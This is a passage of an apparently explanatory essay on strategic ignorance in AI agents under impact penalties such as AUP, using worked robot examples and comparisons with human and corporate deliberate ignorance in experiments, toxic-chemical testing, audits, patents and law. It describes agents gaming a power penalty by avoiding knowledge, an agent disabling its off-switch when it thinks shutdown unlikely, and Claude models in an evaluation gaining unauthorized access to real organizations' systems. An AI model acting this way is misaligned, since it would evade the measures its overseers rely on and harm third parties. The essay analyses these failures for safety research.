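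Salge and colleagues were building agents that seek empowerment, which gives the agents a reason to sample more. An agent that was penalized on the same estimate and could choose its sample size would do best to take a single sample, because it would find only one outcome and its estimated empowerment would be 0 bits.

As with the label, completing the search would add no penalty by itself if the designer used the robot's latest estimates for both terms in the AUP formula, but it could increase the penalty for later moves. Suppose the delivery requires moving the first of the three crates anyway, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A robot that knows the way out estimates its power at 0.81 if it moves this crate now and 0.729 if it waits a step, so the move incurs a penalty of 0.081λ. For a robot that hasn't worked out the sequence, both estimates are practically zero, and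 so is the penalty.

### Eight rooms or two

An agent can also lower its measured power by using a model that leaves out distinctions. Suppose a robot is in a hall from which it can reach eight rooms, four in each wing. If its model represents each room separately, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. This falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit, if the model distinguishes only the east wing from the west wing. The robot can do the same things in both cases, because its motors and the doors are the same.

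If the robot must deliver a crate to one particular room, the two-wing model is bad because the robot would find the right wing but then have to guess among four rooms. But the robot could group the rooms differently. The table gives the scores when the penalty is 0.2 per bit.

| What the model distinguishes | Registered power | Expected delivery reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight rooms | 3 bits | 1 | 0.4 |
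| East wing and west wing | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| The right room and everywhere else | 1 bit | 1 | 0.8 |

The robot can make the delivery perfectly with the third model, but the empowerment calculated from that model is only a third as large. A penalty on power calculated this way therefore favors models that keep only the distinctions the task needs. The problem is hard to notice because the robot performs its task as well as before, and the loss appears only when someone asks it to deliver to a different room.

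A cruder model also lowers the averaged measure behind AUP. If each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular room, a robot with the full model can achieve every goal, so its registered power is 1. With either of the two-part models, it has to guess within a group of rooms, so its registered power is 0.25.

Not every simplification has this effect. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent can lump together starting situations without lowering its calculated empowerment if each of its actions would have the same results in all of them. For example, a robot that can't tell two identical halls apart calculates the same empowerment as one that can, provided the doors lead to the same places. Calculated empowerment falls when the agent's model blurs the results of its actions or confuses situations in which the same action does different things.

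### Where a crude model comes from

Designers may choose a crude model on purpose. Salge and colleagues describe restricting the empowerment calculation to an agent's location sensors, so that it measures only the agent's influence over its future location. A penalty based on this measure would ignore a robot's ability to lock doors or start machines from where it stands, but the designer, not the robot, would have decided what counts as power.

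Limited capacity has a similar result, even if neither the designer nor the robot wanted it. A small network may not be able to represent eight rooms separately, and a planner with little time may never discover where some doors lead.

The penalty can also make a model cruder if it affects how the model is trained. Suppose a single training process adjusts the robot's model to minimize its average prediction error plus λ times its registered empowerment, both in bits. The robot spends nearly all its time in the hall and goes through a door on a fraction f of its steps. Merging the rooms into two wings leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about where the robot will end up each time it uses a door, which adds 2f to the average error. Merging also reduces the penalty by about 2λ, so it lowers the total when λ is above f. If the robot uses a door on 5% of its steps, a λ of 0.06 is enough. The incentive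 to merge is strongest for options the robot seldom uses, because mistakes about them add little to its average error.

Training blocks this pressure if it adjusts the model only to reduce prediction errors. The merged model then has no advantage, and training corrects it as far as capacity and data allow. Salge and colleagues say that in their setting they can completely separate learning the model from calculating empowerment. Turner and colleagues did something similar in SafeLife by freezing the network before applying the penalty. Even with this separation, the pressure can act indirectly if the agent chooses what data to collect or designers copy the agents that score best.

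Selection can simplify what an agent perceives, as it did in earlier experiments that Salge and colleagues mention. Those experiments favored empowerment but penalized each sensor. Some sensors reliably disappeared, while others provided enough empowerment to be kept. If selection penalized empowerment instead, the sensors that provided the most would probably be among the first to disappear.

Designers could try to tell the causes apart by experiment. If they retrain the agent with λ at zero and the missing distinctions return, the penalty was responsible. If a larger network restores them at the same λ, limited capacity was at least part of the cause. Neither change would restore distinctions that are missing because of how the sensors or the measure were designed.

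### Does refining one's options still pay?

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for examining one's options more closely, which is the opposite of keeping a crude model. In their example, an arborist and a baker are fighting over a rare orange. When they consider what "dividing the orange" could mean, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

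In their model, an agent splits the option it currently likes best into two finer ones. They prove that its expected gain from doing so is strictly positive under two main conditions. The agent must think it possible that the finer options differ in value, and its current valuation of the original option must equal the valuation it expects to have after considering the finer ones. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers is greater than any weighted average that gives both some weight.

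Suppose the robot's best option is "go around the back", which it values at 0.5. It expects a closer look to reveal two ways of doing this, one worth 0.9 and the other 0.1, but it doesn't yet know which is which. Looking closer lets it pick the better way, for a gain of 0.4. Suppose also that half of the auxiliary goals need one way and half need the other, so looking closer also raises the robot's registered power from 0.5 to 1. Its score changes by 0.4 − 0.5λ, so it does better by keeping the crude option when λ is above 0.8.

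So the guarantee fails once the penalty is added. The theorem still holds for the task reward alone, and it holds for each auxiliary goal alone, which is why refining raises registered power. But the difference between the two gains can be positive or negative. The theorem's condition about valuations is the one that fails. If the robot examined its options and then went around the back by whichever way came first, it would still earn 0.5 on average for the delivery, but its score would be 0.5 − 0.5λ. It therefore expects the original option to be worth less after the closer look, just as the reader of the crime novel expects reading it to be worth less once she knows the ending.

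London and Mohseni also consider refinements that each take a fixed amount off the agent's payoff and bring smaller and smaller gains. The agent should continue until the next gain is less than that amount, and shouldn't start if even the first gain is too small. This rule doesn't work for a power penalty, because the penalty depends on what each refinement reveals. The first might add a lot of power and help little with the task, while the second adds little power and helps a lot. An agent that judged them one at a time could then stop too early, as it could with a series of small clues.

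### Becoming a better thinker

When Turner proposed AUP in 2018, he expected the penalty to be less robust for less intelligent agents, because they probably wouldn't model the deep connections between their abilities to achieve different goals. He thought this weakness would disappear as agents became more capable. The crate puzzle gives some reason to doubt this, because an agent that scores better by missing such connections has less reason to learn to model them.

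He also conjectured that AUP would steeply penalize general self-improvement as soon as an agent realized its benefits. The agent would then make only the smallest improvements its task required, which is what a designer worried about runaway improvement would want. If he is right, a better planning method, which helps with almost any goal, would be heavily penalized, but a trick for stacking one kind of crate would not. Before the agent realizes what an improvement could do, it registers no gain in power from it, but it also has little reason to make it.

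In his third claim, Turner suspected that trying as hard as possible to minimize impact would itself have an impact, because an agent that is part of the physical world uses energy when it deliberates. He imagined that the agent might respond by switching to a milder decision rule, and he listed this as an unsolved problem. The penalty here would depend on how much the agent computes, whereas the penalty in the crate puzzle depends on what the agent finds. All this was conjecture, and Turner's experiments did not test it.

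### Must the agent think of an option in order to avoid it?

An obvious objection to the idea of avoiding a thought is that the robot would apparently have to discover the way out through the loading bay before it could know that it would be better off not discovering it. By then, its registered power would have risen.

But an agent can estimate whether a search is worth doing from the kind of search it is. The robot only has to know that it is facing a puzzle about exits, that such puzzles sometimes have solutions, and that solutions tend to raise its penalty. Every theory of the value of computation depends on estimates like this, since an agent that already knew the result would have no need to compute it. London and Mohseni's agent likewise assigns probabilities to what it might learn by looking more closely, without knowing which distinctions it will find.

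The objection does show that avoidance will often be imprecise. Suppose half of the robot's puzzles are about shelves, and solving one is worth 0.1 to its deliveries and adds no power. The other half are about exits, and solving one is worth 0.02 and adds 0.3 to its power. A robot that can tell them apart in advance should always solve the shelf puzzles and skip the exit puzzles when λ is above about 0.07. A robot that can't tell them apart expects an average net gain of 0.06 − 0.15λ per puzzle. At λ = 0.2, it solves them all, including the exit puzzles, which lower its score. At λ = 0.6, it solves none and loses the benefit of the shelf puzzles.

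Training can make avoidance a habit, so the robot doesn't have to decide each time whether to think. This answers the objection that such a decision is itself thinking and would require a prior decision, leading to a regress. Because choosing computations optimally is intractable, *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) proposes an algorithm that learns a good approximation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to the reasoning of language models. Neither paper involves a power penalty, but if the training score included one, the same kind of learning could teach the robot to skip its searches of the crates, much as it might lose the habit of reading labels.

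The objection is strongest when the thought takes no effort. If a single obvious move opened the loading bay, the robot would probably see it as soon as it looked at the crates, before it could decide not to think about it. But if a plan took thousands of steps to find, the robot would have thousands of chances to stop searching.

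## What do people and institutions do when they are penalized for what they know?

The thresholds for λ so far come from arithmetic about an invented robot. People and companies face real versions of the robot's choice whenever knowing something could leave them with a guilty conscience, a fine or a lawsuit, and researchers have studied what they do.

### Free information about someone else's loss

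Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people who share money in experiments really care about the other person. They used the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, decides how much she and a stranger each get. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, describes the design and results. In the basic version, option A gave the dictator $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave each $5. Most dictators (74%) chose B.

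In another version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but she didn't know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A gave the stranger $5 and B gave $1, so A was better for both people. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button.

Forty-four percent of the dictators didn't click, and 86% of those chose A. Among the dictators who clicked and found that A would leave the stranger with $1, only 25% chose it.

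A dictator who clicks and then always does what is better for the stranger earns $5.50 on average and leaves the stranger with $5. A dictator who takes A without clicking earns $6 and leaves the stranger with $3 on average. Taking A without clicking therefore earned dictators 50 cents more and cost strangers $2, on average.

The money alone doesn't explain why anyone would avoid the button. A dictator who clicks can still take A, so by Good's argument, if she cares only about who gets how much, she loses nothing by looking. A completely selfish dictator also gains nothing by looking, so she may not bother to click. But only 26% took A in the basic version, while 44% left the button alone, so selfishness probably doesn't explain everyone who didn't click.

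Some of them must have been worse off knowing. Suppose a dictator feels as bad as if she had lost g dollars when she takes A knowing it leaves the stranger with $1, and doesn't feel bad otherwise. Without clicking, she takes A and gets $6. If she clicks, half the time she finds no conflict and still gets $6. The rest of the time she chooses between A, which is now worth 6 − g dollars to her, and B, which is worth $5. If g is 0.40, she takes A, and clicking leaves her 20 cents worse off on average. If g is 1 or more, clicking leaves her 50 cents worse off on average, and no more than that however strong her conscience is, because she can take B when she finds a conflict.

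The robot's loss has no such limit. The dictator feels guilty only if she knowingly acts selfishly, so she can avoid guilt by choosing B. The robot gets the same penalty for reading the label whichever route it then takes, and that penalty keeps growing with λ.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment double-blind, with a design that controlled for other explanations, and confirmed the finding. But the amount of avoidance varies a lot. In one later experiment with nearly the same design, 78% of the dictators looked. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information, and altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided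 it.

They also found evidence consistent with people using ignorance as an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. Vu suggests that moralistic appeals may make this worse by threatening people's self-image, and recommends alternatives such as making the ethical option the default, although she adds that the idea needs more systematic testing. In the arithmetic above, too, raising g from 0.40 to 1 would make more people behave well once they had looked, but would also raise the cost of looking from 20 cents to 50.

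Spiekermann describes another possible explanation, from his work with Weiss. Some people may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain that their choice would hurt someone. On this view, they are sincerely following a rule that depends on what they know, as many legal rules do, and are not making excuses.

### Which kind of ignorance is this?

Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel, in *Homo Ignorans* (2016), define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. They classify it by the purpose it serves:

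- **Regulating emotion.** A patient refuses a test because she would dread the result.
- **Keeping suspense.** A reader doesn't look up who the villain is.
- **Improving performance.** Someone avoids learning the odds against her because she would stop trying.
- **Strategy.** A person gains an advantage over others, controls her own later behavior or escapes responsibility.
- **Fairness.** An orchestra auditions players behind a screen.
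- **Saving attention.** Someone ignores most of the news because she couldn't take it all in.

The robot's motive is closest to the strategic one, especially avoiding liability, because it stays ignorant to escape a penalty for knowing. The self-control that Carrillo and Mariotti model is also strategic, but the robot doesn't distrust its later self. The robot is mathematically similar to the reader of the crime novel, since knowledge itself lowers the score in both cases, but it isn't preserving anything it enjoys.

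The definition covers only conscious choices. A planning robot that calculates the penalty and so leaves the label unread arguably meets the definition. A robot that lost the habit of reading labels during training does not, although the two may behave the same way.

### Chemicals that nobody had tested

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that American courts gave chemical makers a reason not to test their products for slow-acting harms such as cancer. Someone who falls ill has to show, using scientific research, that the product more likely than not caused her illness. She can rarely pay for such research, and government laboratories test few chemicals. She usually has no case if the maker hasn't done any research either, but her lawyers can use any research in which the maker found a risk.

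The main evidence that makers avoided testing is how little anyone knew. Wagner draws on a survey that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published in 1984. It estimated how many substances of each kind had no toxicity information at all:

| Type of substance | No toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and the inactive ingredients in them | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% |
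| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 82% |

The last three rows cover 48,523 chemicals, most of which no law required anyone to test. *Toxic Ignorance*, an Environmental Defense Fund report, found no significant improvement 13 years later.

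These figures fit Wagner's explanation but don't prove it. She notes that a cancer study of one chemical cost $2 million to $4 million, that customers tended to assume products were safe anyway, and that competitors could use the results without paying. A maker might have skipped the tests for any of these reasons, even if no court would ever have used the results against it. If cost were the main obstacle, we would expect companies to do more testing of chemicals they made in large quantities, since they could spread the cost over more sales, but the survey found no such pattern. That is some evidence for Wagner, but it is hard to interpret because companies that sell more of a chemical may also have more to lose from a bad result.

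US regulation also gives chemical makers a reason not to test their products. The law requires them to report evidence that a chemical is dangerous, and a maker who reports some can expect demands for more tests or limits on sales. Regulators will probably not contact a maker who has nothing to report. Only about 17% of companies' notices for new chemicals contained any information about long-term safety.

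The drugs and pesticides in the table had to be tested and approved before sale, and they have the best records. This suggests that a duty to test works, at least in part. But people swallow drugs, so companies and regulators had other reasons to study them.

### Audits that help the regulator

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies companies that can check whether they are breaking environmental rules. Checking takes work. Occidental Petroleum, for example, estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four facilities in Texas.

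The Coors brewery in Colorado carried out an expensive review and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review. Lawyers and business groups said companies were avoiding audits for fear of being fined for what they found. Their statements and the Coors case show that the fear had a basis, but they don't show how many audits it prevented.

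Pfaff and Sanchirico explain the incentive with a model. To illustrate it with made-up numbers, suppose a problem at a plant causes harm worth 100. Fixing it costs either 40 or 150, with equal probability, and the company can't fix it without an audit, which costs 10. The regulator detects the harm 20% of the time without an audit and 50% of the time with one, because an audit leaves records. The fine is 200, so a company that does an audit but doesn't fix the problem expects to pay 100, the same as the harm.

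- Without an audit, the company expects to pay 20% of 200, or 40.
- With an audit, it fixes the problem if that costs 40 and otherwise expects to pay 100 in fines. This averages 70, and the audit brings it to 80.

The company is therefore better off skipping the audit, even if it were free. But the audit would benefit society, because it would lower the total cost of harm, repairs and auditing from 100 to 80.

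The audit makes the company more likely to be fined for harm it will leave in place, which costs it 30 on average in this example. The company also gets too little credit for what it fixes, because a repair prevents harm worth 100 but saves the company only the 40 it would have expected to pay if it hadn't looked.

The company still wouldn't look for problems if it were fined only for those worth fixing, because it would expect to pay 20 without an audit and 30 with one. Pfaff and Sanchirico prove more generally that if investigating raises the chance of a fine, the usual liability rules can't encourage both the right amount of investigating and the right amount of fixing.

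### Patents and paper trails

In patent law, people avoid useful technical knowledge, which makes this the closest of these cases to the warehouse label. A US court can award up to three times the ordinary damages against a company that infringes a patent, and courts generally reserve this for infringers who knew about the patent. Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri, in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003), describe how lawyers respond by advising companies to tell their engineers not to read patents. The engineers then miss technical information that the patent system exists to publish. The evidence is mostly lawyers' reports of their own advice, and engineers may have other reasons for not reading patents, such as how difficult they often are to read.

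An engineer who has read a patent can also sometimes design around it, and then the company pays nothing. The robot has no such option, because it is penalized even if it leaves the door shut.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies how organizations use ignorance after something has gone wrong. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), she examines how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic that doctors later linked to liver failure. She argues that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to show that they knew the least about a drug's safety, because whoever knew could be held responsible. A case study like this can show how ignorance helps an organization, but not how much more the organization would have known if knowledge had carried no risk.

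It can also be hard to tell whether an organization avoided learning something or only avoided leaving proof. Spiekermann distinguishes trying to manage one's own beliefs from trying to manage other people's. He describes an experiment in which Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had readers of a German newspaper share either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. The readers knew which sum they had. When the stranger wouldn't find out, 7.6% of those dividing €3,000 gave exactly €500, as if they were splitting €1,000 equally. Only 2.6% did so when the stranger would find out.

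### When does liability make companies find out?

Steven Shavell published the standard analysis of this question in 1992. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarize his result in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. A company has the right incentive to learn about risks under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, where it pays only if it took too little care, whether it has that incentive depends on the details of the rule.

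Suppose a product will cause an accident unless the maker adds a guard, which costs 30. The damage will be 100 if the product is dangerous and 10 if it isn't, and the two are equally likely. A free study would reveal whether the product is dangerous. Without the study, a maker that has to pay for all damage will add the guard, since 30 is less than the average damage of 55. With the study, it will add the guard only if the product is dangerous and otherwise pay the 10. Its average cost falls from 30 to 20, so the study is worth 10 to the maker. The study is worth the same to society, because the maker bears all the costs.

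The table compares this with other rules.

| When the maker has to pay | Cost without the study | Cost with the study | Value of the study to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any harm | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Only if it left a dangerous product unguarded | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Only for harm it knew about in advance | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The middle rule, a form of negligence, makes the maker too eager to learn, because if it finds that the product isn't dangerous, it can leave off the guard without paying for the small accidents that follow. Louis Kaplow and Shavell identified this effect. The last rule resembles the robot's penalty and makes free information worth −20. Without the study, the maker leaves off the guard and pays nothing, while its customers suffer average damage of 55.

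Wagner thinks that Shavell's favorable result for strict liability rests on a mistaken assumption that victims can prove their case without the maker's research. If they can't, the maker in the example pays for harm only if it has done the study, so the last row of the table describes strict liability too. Pfaff and Sanchirico similarly point out that investigating doesn't raise the chance of a fine in Shavell's model. Wagner's objection seems strong for long-term chemical hazards. It has less force for immediate injuries, because victims can usually prove what caused them.

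Insurance can also make companies prefer not to know whether their products are dangerous. A company that doesn't know can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it finds out first, the price in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model depends on what it found. A company that dislikes risk may prefer the certain average price to this gamble. But finding out also helps the company choose the right precautions, so it can leave the company better or worse off overall.

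### How the law answers ignorance

Courts sometimes respond to deliberate ignorance by treating it as knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had driven a car from Mexico with marijuana in a hidden compartment. He claimed not to know what was in the compartment. The court held that someone who is aware of a high probability that he is carrying drugs, and deliberately avoids finding out, can count as knowing.

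The Supreme Court applied a similar rule to patents in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that to be willfully blind, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

This covers someone who already suspects the answer, but it doesn't clearly cover a chemical maker that has no particular reason to think its product causes cancer and runs no tests. Nor would it easily cover the robot, which knows it would learn something from the label but gives each lever only a 50% chance of being the right one.

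A broader standard makes people liable for what they should have known. Suppose the maker in the example pays only if it knew about the harm or a court decides it should have done the study. If the chance of that court decision is s, skipping the study and the guard costs the maker 55s on average, while doing the study costs 20. The maker therefore does the study if s is above about 36%.

In Wagner's account, companies that tested couldn't count on this standard to protect them. Some states protected a maker whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed, but others didn't, and the person suing could usually choose where to sue. A company whose testing fell slightly short could lose the protection and then have its own results used against it in court. So the standard could make it riskier to stay ignorant without reliably protecting companies that tested.

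Legislators can also require tests directly, but this works only for things a test can reveal. Wagner separates uncertainty that research could remove from uncertainty that it can't. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take 3 million exposed animals and 3 million for comparison. But one or two laboratory tests are enough for a first screening of many chemicals. She argues that courts should stop making victims bear the consequences when the maker could have answered a question cheaply but didn't. Wagner's later *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) proposes using liability to make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

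A duty to test doesn't guarantee good tests. When the National Research Council examined 170 tests of ordinary commercial chemicals, it judged 57 of them inadequate.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that discover, report and correct their own violations. Under the 1995 policy, as Pfaff and Sanchirico describe it, the agency waived the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness if a company found the violation through regular audits, reported it within 10 days and fixed it within 60. A company that found the violation some other way got 75% off that part.

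The policy excluded repeated violations and any that might cause serious harm. A company that suspected a minor violation could therefore investigate with some confidence, but one that feared a serious one had no such assurance.

By 2000, 21 states had gone further by creating a privilege that kept audit documents out of court and protected them from the other side's requests for evidence (*Big Field, Small Potatoes*, 2004). In the example of the plant, a perfect privilege would keep the chance of detection at 20% after an audit. Auditing would then cost the company 50 instead of 80, but not auditing would still cost only 40. The privilege would remove the penalty for knowing, but the fines would still be too low to make the audit worthwhile.

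Pfaff and Sanchirico propose larger fines for companies that didn't audit themselves. If the fine for a company without an audit rises from 200 to 500, its expected fine rises from 40 to 100, while an audit still costs it 80 in all. The company now gains 20 by auditing, the same as society does. It gets the lower fine whatever it finds, even if it doesn't report or fix the problem.

The regulator may not be able to tell which companies have looked for violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using signs such as how the regulator found the violation, whether the company reported it, and what the company has already repaired. How far a designer could use such a rule for an AI agent depends partly on whether she can observe what the agent chose not to examine.

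### Developers of AI systems

Some AI developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a new model has a dangerous ability, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks. Like the chemical maker, such a developer faces a cost if it finds a danger. Suppose the safeguards cost 10 and the developer thinks there is an even chance that the model has the ability. If the developer must add safeguards only after a test finds the ability, testing raises its expected cost from 0 to 5.

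Requiring developers to act unless they can rule out the danger has the opposite effect. A developer that hasn't tested must pay the cost of 10, while testing gives it an even chance of avoiding that cost, so the value of the test changes from −5 to +5.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acted on an unresolved danger in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This was one company's decision under its own policy, so it doesn't show that developers generally will do the same.

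Neither rule makes developers want good tests. Suppose a weak test misses the dangerous ability 30% of the time, and everyone accepts its result. The developer then pays for safeguards in only 35% of cases instead of 50%, which saves it 1.5 on average if the rule is that danger must be ruled out. That rule replaces the reason to avoid testing with a reason to test badly, so outsiders would need to judge the quality of the test as well as whether it took place.

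Outsiders can't easily tell whether duties triggered by test findings have discouraged AI developers from testing, because a test that nobody ran leaves no result. Developers also have other reasons to test. They want to know what their models can do in order to sell them, and a serious accident could cost them far more than the safeguards. A developer that promises to test at set intervals can less easily avoid learning what its models can do, though it may still choose how thoroughly to test.

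### Where the robot differs

People in these cases often suspect the truth already. A dictator who avoids the button knows there is an even chance of hurting the stranger, and a company that fears an audit may have a good idea what it would find. In law, a suspicion may carry no penalty until it is strong enough to count as knowledge, so a company can gain by stopping its inquiries just before that point.

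Registered power usually has no such threshold. When the robot became 70% sure of one lever, its registered power rose from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is penalized for suspicion as well as for certainty. Once it strongly suspects something, it gains less by avoiding proof than a company might.

Another difference is that the dictators seem to want to be selfish without feeling selfish, so they may look more readily if nobody makes the choice sound like a test of character. A planning robot that maximizes a penalized score has no self-image to protect, so describing the label differently would not change its calculation. The 40% average from the experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI agents would avoid information. For planning robots with a known formula, the prediction is usually that either all of them would avoid it or none would, depending on whether λ is above or below the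 threshold.

A company can also learn something and hide the evidence. It may discuss a problem by telephone instead of in writing, or keep a study secret. The robot can't hide what it knows from the penalty if the penalty uses the same world model that the robot uses to plan. If the two models are separate, the robot might seem ignorant because it has knowledge that the penalty doesn't count.

Companies can also end up ignorant without deciding to. Wagner cites George Eads and Peter Reuter's study of nine companies, which found that many departments worked on each product and that managers could wrongly assume someone else had tested it. Staff gained by getting products to market quickly. Other researchers she cites add that managers have often moved to another job by the time long-term harm appears. Ignorance can then persist because the people who skip the tests do well, even if no one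 has weighed whether knowing would be worse than not knowing. This is closer to the robots whose designers copied the highest scorers than to the robot that plans.

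## Is an agent that does not know its options safer?

Ignorance of its options might make an agent safer if the worry is that it will use its power on purpose, because it can't plan to use an option it doesn't know about. An untested chemical is different, since it can cause cancer whether or not its maker knows about the danger. A designer who doesn't want robots wandering into other rooms might be glad that the warehouse robot doesn't read the label.

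The case for ignorance goes like this:

1. An agent can deliberately use only the options that its world model represents.
2. Strategic ignorance leaves fewer options in the model.
3. So a strategically ignorant agent is less likely to misuse its power deliberately.

In a 2018 list of open questions about AUP, Turner had a hunch that an agent with a terrible model was unlikely to have a large impact, assuming nobody initially put it near the means to do so. He was thinking of agents whose models happen to be bad, rather than agents with a reason to keep them bad.

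### How much does ignorance take away?

A robot that leaves the label unread still has both levers in its model, but it doesn't know which one works. If going through the door ever served its goal, it could guess and would get through half the time.

A four-digit storeroom code gives better protection, because a single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. But if the keypad allows unlimited attempts, the robot can try one code per second and get in within three hours. Ignorance protects well only when there are many possibilities and few chances to try them.

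The penalty is also a poor way to choose which facts to keep from an agent. The agent still learns whatever helps its task reward enough to outweigh the penalty. If that reward is wrong, the agent may have the strongest reason to learn about the options its designers would want it to leave alone.

### When the robot starts reading

At λ = 0.6, the robot leaves the label unread because reading it loses 0.3 and adds only 0.2 to the delivery's value. Now suppose a blocked aisle slows the long route, so that it yields 0.65 instead of 0.8. Reading the label then adds 0.35, so the robot reads it for a net gain of 0.05, even though neither the robot nor the penalty has changed.

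A second delivery would have the same effect under AUP's stepwise baseline, because the robot would incur the 0.3 penalty once and gain 0.2 twice. Afterwards it can go through the door for any purpose without a further penalty, because it already registers everything it could do there. So if the label is worth more than 0.3 even once, the protection ends permanently, unless the robot forgets what it read.

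Not knowing the right lever does make the robot somewhat safer, because it will use the door only for a gain of more than 0.3. A robot that already knew the lever would use the door for the slightest gain. But ignorance only stops the robot from pursuing small gains, so it would not stop an agent with as much to gain as Minsky's planet-converting machine.

The barrier also makes testing less informative. An operator who tests the robot while the aisle is clear will see it ignore the door every time, and may conclude that it never uses doors.

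Operators can also end an agent's ignorance. Turner suggested starting an agent with a small allowance for impact and increasing it slowly, so that the agent's effects wouldn't surprise anyone, but he noted that operators can't know which new plans a larger allowance permits until they try it. A larger allowance also changes what a strategically ignorant agent knows. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.35 reduces the penalty for reading the label to 0.175, and the robot reads it. If the agent has been avoiding many facts with thresholds near 0.4, it will start learning all of them after the same small change.

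Operators may well make that change. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner said he had become less hopeful about limiting the impact of very capable AI in this way. One reason he gave was that competing firms would each be tempted to allow their systems a little more impact, and he expected them to go too far.

### Power that the agent does not register

Even while an agent doesn't know what an option does, its ignorance prevents only deliberate use. Suppose an unmarked switch in the warehouse turns off the ventilation, and a robot that doesn't know this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bumping into it each day. Over 250 working days, the chance of at least one accident is about 22%. Habit can also lead a robot to use an option unknowingly. A robot that has learned to press every panel it passes, because panels used to open loading bays, will keep pressing them in a building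 where one opens a chemical store.

A robot that understood the switch could avoid it, and AUP would give it a reason to, since shutting off the ventilation would set back many auxiliary goals. According to Turner, one advantage of AUP during training is that an agent becomes far less likely to take an action as soon as it realizes the consequences are large. Until then, the penalty doesn't restrain it.

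Whether ignorance is safer here depends on how likely a robot that knows about the switch is to hit it on purpose, and how likely one that doesn't know is to hit it by accident. Suppose 5% of robots have a goal that turning off the ventilation would serve, and that a robot that knows about the switch never hits it by accident. Robots that know about the switch then cause harm 5% of the time, and ignorant robots do so 22% of the time. If a cover over the switch cuts the risk of an accident to 0.1%, ignorance is safer.

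Turner's off-switch example shows how much an agent's beliefs can matter. If the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that someone is about to switch it off, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1.9 on his scale. The task can never be worth more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, the penalty is only 0.002, and the agent might disable the switch for a trivial convenience. In his example, the agent sees a person getting the switch ready and the penalty goes back up to 1.9, but an agent that wasn't watching would miss this.

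### Warnings and instructions in the same manual

Under AUP, whether a power penalty keeps an agent ignorant of the harm it does depends on where the warning appears. The penalty could discourage the agent from learning about the harm because knowing how to avoid harm is itself a useful ability.

Suppose the robot has to pass one of two shelves to make its delivery. One shelf is loose and will spill its goods if the robot passes it, but the task reward ignores spills. Half of the robot's auxiliary goals need the goods intact, and the other half need the robot to get into the storeroom. If the robot picks a shelf at random, half of these goals have a 50% chance of becoming impossible, so the average value across all of them falls by 0.25 and the penalty is 0.25λ. The robot could avoid this penalty by reading a notice that identifies the loose shelf. Reading it adds nothing to the robot's registered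 power, because the robot could already keep the goods safe by doing nothing. The robot therefore reads the notice at any positive λ.

But suppose the warning is in a manual that also contains the storeroom code. Reading the manual then adds 0.5 to the robot's registered power, so the robot would incur a penalty of 0.5λ to save 0.25λ. If it makes the delivery, it will leave the manual closed at every positive λ and spill the goods half the time. A penalty only on gains in power is worse, because it gives the robot no reason to read even the separate notice.

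Turner explained on AXRP why he used the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's. If people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do what they really want, their losses are limited. He added that the agent's ability to achieve a goal doesn't always measure what the goal is worth to people. The argument also depends on the agent knowing what it can still do. An agent that doesn't know the shelf is loose can destroy the goods while its model shows no loss.

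### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Some AI models have affected real organizations while apparently unaware that they could act outside a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the models connected, and they gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

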